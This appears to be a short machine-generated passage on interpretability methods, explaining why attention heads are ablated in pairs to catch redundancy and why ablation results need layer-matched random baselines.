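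Ablating both heads of a suspected pair matters because either could compensate for the loss of the other. If ablating one head does no harm but ablating both does, they probably share a function. If ablating both does no harm, the model may not need that function on the test text.

Each intervention also needs a baseline. For an ablation, this means removing many random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads from each layer as the tested set. Without this matching, a metric could appear to identify dispensable heads simply because the selected heads are in less important layers.
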